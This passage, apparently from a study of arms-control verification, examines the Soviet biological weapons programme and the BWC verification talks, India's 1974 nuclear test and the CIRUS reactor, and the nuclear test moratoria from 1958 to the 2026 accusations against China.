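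Yeltsin promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts. More scientists defected in 1992, among them Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat. The United States and Britain concluded that the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its biological facilities, including those of the Ministry of Defence.

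Visits to civilian sites continued until 1994 and confirmed what the Americans and British already believed, but the Ministry of Defence sites stayed closed. Russian negotiators used the agreement's promise of reciprocal access to demand visits to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone entered a Russian military site. The talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian obstruction and Yeltsin's indifference. The Americans and British had no deadline to enforce and no penalty to threaten, so Russia could keep its military sites closed by prolonging the talks.

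Aid worked better than diplomacy at the civilian sites. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities, and programme staff gained regular access to them. Leitenberg considers this good evidence that those sites had turned to legitimate work. He could not conclude the same about the three main military institutes, which outsiders have never inspected.

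Zilinskas reports that Russia went back on Yeltsin's confession after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, and that it now maintains that the Soviet programme was always defensive.

### Did distrust of the United States drive the decision?

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme. If the deception caused that decision, verification might have prevented it by showing Moscow that the United States had ended its offensive programme.

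Leitenberg calls the deception operation foolish, but he interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior programme scientists and concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision. The available Central Committee documents never mention the operation, but this is weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, when officials would have had little reason to discuss an agent's reports from 1970. His interviews are stronger evidence, though the records from the time of the decision remain closed. His joint history with Zilinskas is less firm and suggests that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

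Soviet distrust went well beyond this one operation. Zilinskas calls disbelief in Nixon's renunciation an important factor. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. American openness may not have helped much. The Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons facility in August 1972, months after the decision, and complained that the visit was superficial. Bidgood and Revill cite a Russian academic's later view that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

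But some people in Moscow may not have believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own sources that the American programme had ended. He also describes how military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to get money for new weapons. The programme's supporters had other reasons to want it. Ovchinnikov, for example, hoped to restore Soviet biology after the damage Lysenko had done. He is credited, perhaps wrongly, with saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

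Zilinskas ends by listing six factors behind the decision. A supposed American programme appears among them only as an argument that scientists made to the Politburo. The other factors include the existing Soviet programme, a civilian industry that could hide a larger programme, the military's habit of copying Western technology, fear of the United States and China, and confidence that the programme would stay secret.

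Distrust probably made the Soviet decision easier without causing it. A planner who believed that the Americans were cheating would want to match them, but one who believed that they had stopped could see a chance to gain a weapon against which they had no defence. Zilinskas lists that kind of surprise among the programme's likely attractions. Inspections in the United States would have removed the first reason but strengthened the second, whereas inspections in the Soviet Union might have changed the decision.

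### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to add verification to the convention after the Cold War. Government experts studied possible measures from 1992 to 1993, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, allowed visits to some of them, and set up an organization that could investigate suspected violations.

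In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would expose secrets of the country's biodefence work and its drug and biotechnology companies. Other states also had objections, including to the export controls that Western countries wanted to keep. But the American rejection ended the negotiations, and states have not agreed on anything similar since.

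The case against verification rests on real features of biology. A weapons programme needs little space, its equipment has ordinary uses, and a small stock can grow again quickly after an inspection. An inspector who finds nothing therefore learns little, and honest laboratories will often look suspicious. Christopher Park makes a current version of this argument in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. He argues that legitimate biology is so common, and so hard to tell from the forbidden kind, that more transparency cannot be expected to show that a state has no biological weapons programme.

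Supporters of a protocol reply that inspections can deter without proving innocence. Suppose a country declares 1,000 sites, of which 45 belong to an offensive programme. Inspectors visit 20 sites a year at random, and when they visit an offensive site they have a one in ten chance of detecting its real purpose. Each visit then has a 0.45% chance of exposing the programme, but over ten years and 200 visits the chance rises to about 59%. If the programme consists of one laboratory, the chance over the same period is only about 2%.

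These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well inspections work for two reasons. A cover story that fools one team will often fool the next, and a violator may leave its worst sites off the list. Still, the Soviet programme was large, and it depended on keeping tens of facilities closed to foreigners for two decades.

Inspections in Iraq offer some practical support. UN inspectors found that the country had imported far more biological supplies than its civilian needs could explain, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had had an offensive programme. But the inspectors worked under a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated state, which gave them powers that no treaty would. The Trilateral visits are a better guide to what a government will accept when it can refuse.

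The objection is therefore a convincing argument that inspectors could not certify a country as free of biological weapons or be relied on to find a small programme. It is a much weaker argument for having no inspections, because a programme as large as the Soviet one would have been far harder to hide from them.

Park suggests that states publish something narrower, such as their military doctrine and training on biological weapons and how they oversee defensive research. An army that plans to use a weapon on a large scale has to train many people, and their instructions are hard to keep secret. But the Soviet case suggests that a large programme can exist without a doctrine that outsiders can find. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former programme scientists over about a decade and still could not establish how the military meant to use the weapons, or against whom.

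### Russian compliance and the verification talks up to October 2026

Suspicion of Russia outlasted the Trilateral process. In February 2012 Putin wrote in a newspaper essay that future weapons would draw on new principles, among them "genetic" ones. His defence minister then promised to carry out the tasks set in the essay, including work on such weapons, although Putin's sentence can be read as a forecast about the world in general. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both point out that a genetic weapon would almost certainly violate the Convention.

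For years the US State Department said in its annual compliance reports that it could not tell whether Russia had ended the Soviet programme. In 2021 and again in 2024, the department assessed that Russia has an active offensive programme. Russia denies this, and the public reports give too little evidence for outsiders to judge the claim. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite images of extensive new construction at one of the three closed military institutes, but satellite images are no better than they were in the 1970s at showing what a laboratory is used for.

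Russia has also accused others. In 2022 it claimed that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine, and it became the first state to take a complaint under the Convention to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments found the charge unconvincing, but the Convention had no neutral body that could examine it and report.

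In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification on the agenda of formal talks for the first time since 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among the seven areas on which the group is to make recommendations. The others include scientific developments, transparency and help for states that suffer an attack.

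Progress has been slow. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February. Its next August session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A seventh revision of the draft followed six days later.

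At the August session, states reached some agreement on a body to review scientific developments. They remained far apart on transfer controls, as they had been in the 1990s, because the wish for access to biological materials and technology conflicts with the right to withhold them from possible weapons programmes. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last five negotiating days before the group reports to the Convention's review conference in 2027. Even if the group agrees on recommendations, the parties would still have to negotiate any inspection system and persuade Russia to open its military institutes.

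## India's 1974 nuclear explosion and the promise of peaceful use

Unlike the Soviet Union, which hid its biological weapons programme and denied that it existed, India told the United States about its first nuclear explosion two hours after the blast, on 18 May 1974. India maintained that it had broken no promise. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. India called the blast a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but India and Canada had never agreed on whether the condition allowed one.

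### The reactor and its conditions

In 1955 Canada agreed to build the reactor as development aid, and it signed the formal agreement on 28 April 1956. According to a summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, labour and local materials, while Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture. Abraham and Ramana quote India's promise that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would serve only peaceful purposes. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. The reactor, named CIRUS after the three countries, operated from 1960 to 2010.

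The American condition was looser than the Canadian one. It limited the heavy water to use "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". A State Department file on India's programme, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), interpreted this as also covering the plutonium the reactor made. That reading is reasonable, but the Canadian text covered plutonium far more clearly because it mentioned the reactor's products.

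Neither condition provided for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the world's nuclear inspections, was founded only in 1957, and Dawn notes that its safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a Canadian official later told an American colleague that Canada had negotiated before anyone stressed safeguards and could not add them in a supplementary agreement.

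Suppliers secured inspections of later reactors. The United States obtained the right to inspect two power reactors at Tarapur when it agreed in 1963 to fuel them, and a Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan also came under inspection. A supplier could demand inspections while India still wanted something from it, but Canada had already handed over CIRUS.

A research reactor produces neutrons, which scientists use to run experiments and make medical isotopes. While it runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. A chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and the owner can then use it in fuel for other reactors or in a bomb. The civilian and military routes share nearly every step. Canada's nuclear regulator judged in 1972 that, without inspectors to account for the material, India could easily divert enough for a first device and record it as scrap or processing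 losses.

### The dispute over peaceful explosions

The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion came from the nuclear powers. In 1957 the United States began a programme called Plowshare to study the use of nuclear blasts for digging canals and harbours, and the Soviet Union later had a larger programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) promised its members a share in the benefits of such explosions but forbade states without nuclear weapons to build the devices. India refused to sign, objecting that the treaty discriminated against states without nuclear weapons.

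Indian representatives told the Americans that using a nuclear explosive to build a canal or a reservoir would not break the promise of peaceful use. The United States replied in a note on 16 November 1970 that the technology of a peaceful explosive is indistinguishable from that of a weapon, so developing one amounts to developing the other. It would therefore not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in an explosive "intended for any purpose".

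A State Department telegram (1970) from the month before explains the timing. Officials feared that India might act on its own reading and then fault the United States for never objecting. According to Firstpost's summary of the exchange, India answered that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for any peaceful purpose.

Canada gave its warning at a higher level. After India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production in about late 1970, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the Indians directly that they should not use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reproduces an American cable of March 1972 that records the warning.

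India therefore knew how both suppliers understood the promise. But it had not accepted their interpretation, and one party usually cannot narrow an agreement alone fifteen years after signing it. The suppliers knew that India disagreed and did not pursue the matter.

### What the suppliers knew before the test

American and Canadian officials had considered almost every element of what happened beforehand. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau expected India to claim that an explosive for peaceful purposes was consistent with its agreements. The October 1972 file correctly identified CIRUS as the likely source of plutonium, because the other foreign-assisted reactors were under inspection.

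They were much less sure whether and when India would test. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official, thought there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna headed the atomic energy commission. Other Canadian officials thought India could not prepare one without giving some sign. The State Department's analysts had warned in January 1972 that an effort to conceal the preparations "may well succeed", because American intelligence was giving the subject so little attention.

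In August 1972 a formal American estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Gandhi apparently approved the final preparations the next month. The National Security Archive takes this date from the historian George Perkovich, who presents it as conjecture. A review after the test concluded that the evidence had justified odds of 60 to 40 that India had decided to test.

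India gave signs that it was preparing a test, but few people followed them up. In spring 1973 John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, could not get access to important people and laboratories, and he suspected that India was preparing a test. The American consulate in Bombay passed this on. Satellites had probably photographed the desert where India tested, but nobody asked analysts to examine the pictures. In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi rated an early test less likely than in previous years.

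Better intelligence might not have stopped India. The strongest sanction in the 1972 file was to withhold enriched uranium from Tarapur, which could eventually have deprived India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity. India could have responded by refusing to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million on the loan for the plant. As in the problem Iklé described, the penalty would also have hurt the country that imposed it. The embassy had already concluded that outside pressure could not influence India's nuclear policy.

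### The test and the reactions

India exploded the device at eight in the morning, more than 100 metres under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. At ten the Indian foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, informed the senior American diplomat in New Delhi, David Schneider. Schneider (1974) reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh described an experiment to keep India abreast of technology for mining and earth moving, and said that India remained absolutely committed against military uses. Schneider answered that the United States did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one.

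Indian scientists put the yield at about 12 kilotons, the energy of 12,000 tons of TNT. Outside estimates have mostly been lower, some only 4 to 6 kilotons. The difference affects how well the device can be said to have worked, but not whether India was allowed to explode it.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once. Firstpost reports that Trudeau called the test a "betrayal". Canada then offered to resume cooperation under tougher safeguards and ended it for good when India declined, according to a minister's account in a 1998 parliamentary debate recorded by openparliament.ca.

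The American response was deliberately mild. Secretary of State Kissinger (1974) cabled from the Middle East that a worldwide campaign against the test would be "highly unwise". He argued that it would antagonize India for no benefit and would hardly affect other countries' programmes. Officials were to answer questions but volunteer nothing. Two days later, the American delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks read a statement that the United States had always opposed proliferation. The statement, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, did not accuse India of breaking a promise.

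Kissinger publicly blamed the explosion on a Canadian reactor that lacked proper safeguards, in a remark quoted in Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference'* (1974) records him admitting privately to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since they had not stopped India from using the heavy water.

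After the test, an American official argued for a stronger response in a memorandum held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The United States had named CIRUS in its 1970 warning, so a weak response would show other governments that they could ignore such warnings. The Soviet Union weakened the penalty further. It had tried to discourage the test but did not criticize India afterwards, and it supplied fuel and equipment when Canada stopped doing so. India still lost much of the foreign help on which its civilian nuclear programme depended.

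### Violation or literal compliance?

India had a serious legal case. It had not joined the NPT, so the treaty's ban on explosive devices did not bind it. The 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful", and its drafters probably did not consider nuclear excavation, which the Americans began to study the following year. Two nuclear powers were openly running such programmes. The United States could hardly call peaceful explosions a contradiction in terms when its officials had considered offering to carry them out for India.

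India had not lied about its interest in nuclear explosives, either. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a second cable from the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reviewed earlier Indian statements and found "no dissimulation". Gandhi, for example, had said a year earlier that India was studying nuclear explosives. That verdict is a little generous, because India concealed its decision to test and its preparations. But India had never accepted the suppliers' reading and then secretly acted against it.

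The 1974 device was also some way from a usable weapon. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a working paper based on Indian archives, finds no programme to develop a bomber or missile alongside it. India's defence ministry argued against treating the test as a deterrent, because the country had no programme to turn the device into a weapon. The government made its basic decision to build nuclear weapons only in the 1980s.

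The weakness in India's case is that it had promised a peaceful purpose, so whether it kept the promise depends on what the explosion was for. India never went on to use nuclear blasts for mining or excavation, and its next tests, in 1998, were openly of weapons. In 1972, American analysts had expected the main reasons for a test to be prestige and a wish to awe neighbours. The French ambassador, Jurgensen (1974), reported within days of the explosion that hardly anyone, even in India, took the "exclusively peaceful" label seriously. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had helped direct the project, said the device had been a bomb.

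Sarkar's (2022) history of the programme, *Ploughshares and Swords*, gives the most convincing account of the motive. Sarkar argues that India's nuclear leaders wanted freedom of action and deliberately kept it unclear which of their technologies were civilian and which were military. If so, the 1974 test was valuable to them because it was both, and asking which it "really" was may miss the point.

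On balance, the test complied with the wording of India's promises, but only on a strained reading, and it defeated what both suppliers had plainly meant. The later use of CIRUS is harder to defend. Dawn reports that the reactor produced much of the plutonium for India's weapons stockpile, and no reading of "peaceful purposes only" covers that. India could argue that Canada had released it from the promise by ending cooperation, but the quoted clause did not make the promise depend on continued aid.

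The case also shows a gap in the chain described earlier of seeing, proving and punishing a breach. Everyone knew about the explosion because India announced it, but the suppliers could not prove a violation because they had never agreed with India on what would count as one. Inspectors at CIRUS could have recorded the plutonium leaving and might have given years of warning, but they could not have determined whether India's use of it broke the promise.

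India took its plutonium from CIRUS, the reactor that nobody inspected, but this is only limited evidence that inspections deterred it from using the others. By 1972, CIRUS had been running for over a decade and Tarapur had produced only small quantities of plutonium, so India would probably have used CIRUS anyway.

### How suppliers changed their terms

The test revealed "the inadequacy of moral suasion", in the words of *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology* (Mazer, 2016). Suppliers responded by changing both the wording of the promise and the means of checking it. Canada began requiring assurances that ruled out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose. France, which had also cooperated with India, began considering new guarantees within nine days of the test, according to *Confidential Note from Pierre Laurent to the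 French Foreign Minister* (Laurent, 1974).

A supplier acting alone risked losing the sale to a less demanding rival, as Canada had found when the Soviet Union replaced it. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, therefore began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on listed nuclear exports and to rule out explosive uses explicitly. Each government applied the guidelines, which were not a treaty, through its own export controls.

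The United States went further in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of nuclear supply to states without recognized nuclear weapons. A buyer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it had built itself. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argued that the law would not have existed without CIRUS and the discovery of a "secret" American role in supplying its heavy water. "Secret" is too strong, since the official's memorandum after the test described that role as widely known, but it did embarrass the United States. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the full-scope condition until 1992.

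These rules gave suppliers a way to check the promise, though some states later cheated under safeguards too. They also kept India out of most nuclear trade for three decades. In 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress to change American law so that cooperation could resume. Critics at the Carnegie Endowment (2006) urged Canada to use its influence over the deal, given Canada's part in India's first bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition in 2008. In 2010 Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India, and CIRUS shut down.

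## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 and went almost three years without a full nuclear test, with no treaty or inspectors. They worried that a rival might conduct a small underground test undetected, whereas everyone knew about India's explosion and the dispute was over what it meant. The Soviet Union then ended the moratorium openly, with two days' notice.

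### Parallel declarations and a rush of last tests

Public fear of radioactive fallout created much of the pressure to stop testing. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew.

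On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one they had announced long before. President Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had put their promise in bold headlines and their conditions in small type, and he went ahead with the American series.

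Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about which side a halt to testing would favour. The deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, expected it to hurt the United States militarily, while the science adviser, James Killian, thought it would preserve the American lead. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organization CNA, McDonnell (2023) argues that this uncertainty made the moratorium easier to accept.

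On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October, the day treaty talks were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Each of the three governments declared its own pause on the condition that the others paused too, and they signed no joint text.

All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the American cut-off date. Eisenhower chose to disregard the two late tests.

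### What instruments could detect

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion traps most of its debris, so a distant observer has to rely on seismic waves, and a small test produces waves similar to those of a small earthquake.

Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how well a monitoring network could detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

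The last American tests before the moratorium cast doubt on these figures. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold for underground tests was closer to 20 kilotons than to five, which would have let a country secretly test a bomb more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to Burr and Montford, this pessimism later proved mistaken, but it shaped American policy for the rest of the moratorium.

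Critics of a ban also worked out how a country might muffle a test, a technique called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas pushes more gently on the walls and the waves are much weaker. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, puts the reduction at a factor of at least 20 to 40, so a 20-kiloton explosion could look like one kiloton or less. The cavity would have to be enormous, and digging it might attract attention. Some other theories were less serious. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled a military argument that the Soviets could test behind the moon, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

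### The dispute over inspections

Inspectors who visited the site of a suspicious tremor might establish what had caused it. By the early 1960s, the United States usually sought 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviets usually offered three inspections a year, and at times none.

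Twenty inspections would have been much more likely than three to catch a secret test. Suppose one of the 100 tremors is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test when they visit one. Twenty inspections then have a 20% chance of catching it, and three have a 3% chance. If the violator carries out five tests in the year, the chance of catching at least one is about 68% with twenty inspections and 14% with three. By the 25% standard of the earlier example, twenty inspections would deter five tests but not a single test, and three would deter neither. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, unless decoupling had hidden the test's tremor altogether.

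Even so, American intelligence judged in April 1961 that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much political damage. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect inspection system for similar reasons. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, insisted on an ironclad inspection system.

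The Soviets said inspectors would be spies. They had some grounds for this, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

As the talks dragged on, the lack of verification became an argument for ending the moratorium. In May 1961 Robert Komer, a White House official, wrote that the military case for resuming tests rested less on what the United States would learn from them than on the growing risk of secret Soviet testing. Less than a month earlier, an intelligence estimate had judged such testing unlikely. Russia's later official list of Soviet tests shows none during the moratorium.

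The two sides came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except underground ones too small to produce a tremor of magnitude 4.75, and to cover those with an unverified moratorium. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and hope of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

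### Free to resume

The American pledge, extended once, expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice before doing so. The Soviet Union was still under its August 1959 promise not to test as long as the United States and Britain refrained.

France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Because France was an American ally, the Soviets could argue that the West was still testing, although they had named only the United States and Britain in their own condition.

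The United States also carried out nuclear experiments too small for anyone to detect. In October 1959 Eisenhower approved a series for January 1960, each with a nuclear yield below that of one pound of TNT, about ten million times smaller than the five-kiloton explosion in the Geneva experts' report. McDonnell could not establish whether the purpose was to make weapons safer or to study decoupling, and concludes that the experiments violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. The formal American pledge had lapsed by then, and nobody had defined the smallest nuclear explosion that counted as a test. But Eisenhower's public position gave no hint of the experiments, and the Soviets could not have known how small they were.

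### The Soviet resumption

When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to accept more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem to blame. In July McNamara recommended preparing to test, and a Gallup poll that month found that Americans favoured testing by two to one.

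The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploded a bomb on 1 September. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months, while Russia's official list gives 59 for the year. They included the largest nuclear explosion ever, which the library puts at 58 megatons and Russian sources at 50.

No country could have organized a series on that scale in two days. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, recalled Khrushchev telling weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume in the autumn. The Soviets had therefore been preparing for weeks while their promise was still in force. This did not break the promise, but it gave them a head start.

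Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests. After a third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first American test followed on 15 September. The Americans had assembled the test series so hastily, with so few instruments, that they learned little from it. They returned to atmospheric testing in April 1962, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year.

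McDonnell attributes the collapse largely to the problem of verification. This convincingly explains why the treaty talks failed, but it explains less well why the Soviets resumed testing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet delegate in Geneva, said that his country had resumed because the United States was ahead in weapons development. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. American officials had worried for years about secret cheating, but the Soviets abandoned the moratorium openly, which inspections could not have prevented. A treaty might have made withdrawal slower and more embarrassing.

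### A ban on tests that outsiders could see

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both sides back to the talks, where they argued again about the number of inspections. Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four a year. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten in informal conversations without an interpreter. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

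In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. In 1959 he had dismissed an American offer to ban only atmospheric tests as "deceptive to the world". Once negotiators left out underground tests, they agreed on a text in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963.

The treaty has no inspectors and hardly needs them, because each party can detect a forbidden test with its own instruments. The limits on battleships between the world wars were similar in this respect. The three original parties never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China did not join, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Debris from some of the superpowers' underground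 tests did cross borders, and the two countries protested to each other but kept the treaty.

The treaty still allowed underground tests, so neither superpower had to stop developing weapons. The American military chiefs supported it in return for a vigorous programme of these tests. Kimball and Boese add that removing the most visible harm also weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The treaty is good evidence that states keep a promise when others would see a breach, but weaker evidence that they will give up something they badly want.

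### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985 and promised to continue the halt until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev went beyond his promise and extended the halt several times. It lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after an American test in February 1987.

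The Reagan administration had several reasons for refusing to join. Some officials remembered 1961 and, as the diplomat Jack Matlock put it, were determined "never to be taken in again". Reagan said that the Soviets had finished their own tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up, a fair suspicion given the timing of the Soviet offer in 1958. Gorbachev had also announced the halt publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. But the administration's main reason was its belief that it had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, which better verification alone would not have changed.

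Bidgood and Revill nevertheless conclude that the moratorium probably improved relations. They cite Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence began to break down Western distrust, and Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who find that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied governments and a few officials. Persistence is a reasonable sign of sincerity, because a government that only wanted publicity could have stopped after five months. In July 1986 the Soviets also let American scientists working with an environmental group set up seismometers near their main test site, which they would hardly have needed to do for propaganda alone.

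It is much harder to show that the moratorium led to later agreements. The two governments began expert talks on testing in July 1986, measured each other's explosions in 1988 and brought two older treaties limiting underground tests into force in 1990. But Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in 1984, before the moratorium, and Gorbachev was changing much else in Soviet policy during it. The moratorium probably helped to build trust, but there is not enough evidence to separate its effect from that of Gorbachev's other changes.

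### Today's moratoria and the accusations of secret tests

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but promised not to test unless the United States did. The main nuclear powers therefore still depend on voluntary moratoria.

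They are much easier to monitor than the moratorium of 1958. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), has 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities in operation, and its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size the Geneva experts hoped to detect. The organization cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, although about 250 experts practiced an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

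The treaty sets no minimum yield. The United States interprets it as forbidding any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which would probably rule out Eisenhower's small experiments. Since 1992, the United States has carried out 34 underground experiments that do not produce such a reaction. Russia and China have similar tunnels and equipment at their own sites, so satellite pictures cannot show whether an experiment produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

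The US government has raised suspicions about Russia and China in its compliance reports since 2019. On 30 October 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing and ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Both denied this. His energy secretary soon played down the order, and it remained unclear whether Trump had meant nuclear explosions.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of testing a weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Their public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, but independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China denied the accusation and urged the United States to recommit to the moratorium.

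The CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that morning, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organization said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found nothing conclusive in the images.

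SWP takes the accusation more seriously. The State Department estimated the yield at 10 tons of TNT. SWP reasons that if China had decoupled the explosion, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, too large for a permitted experiment. But this assumes the explosion was decoupled, as a secret test would be, and then uses the resulting yield as evidence of a secret test. SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, which counts against that explanation, though estimates for such weak signals can be far off. The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out a Chinese test.

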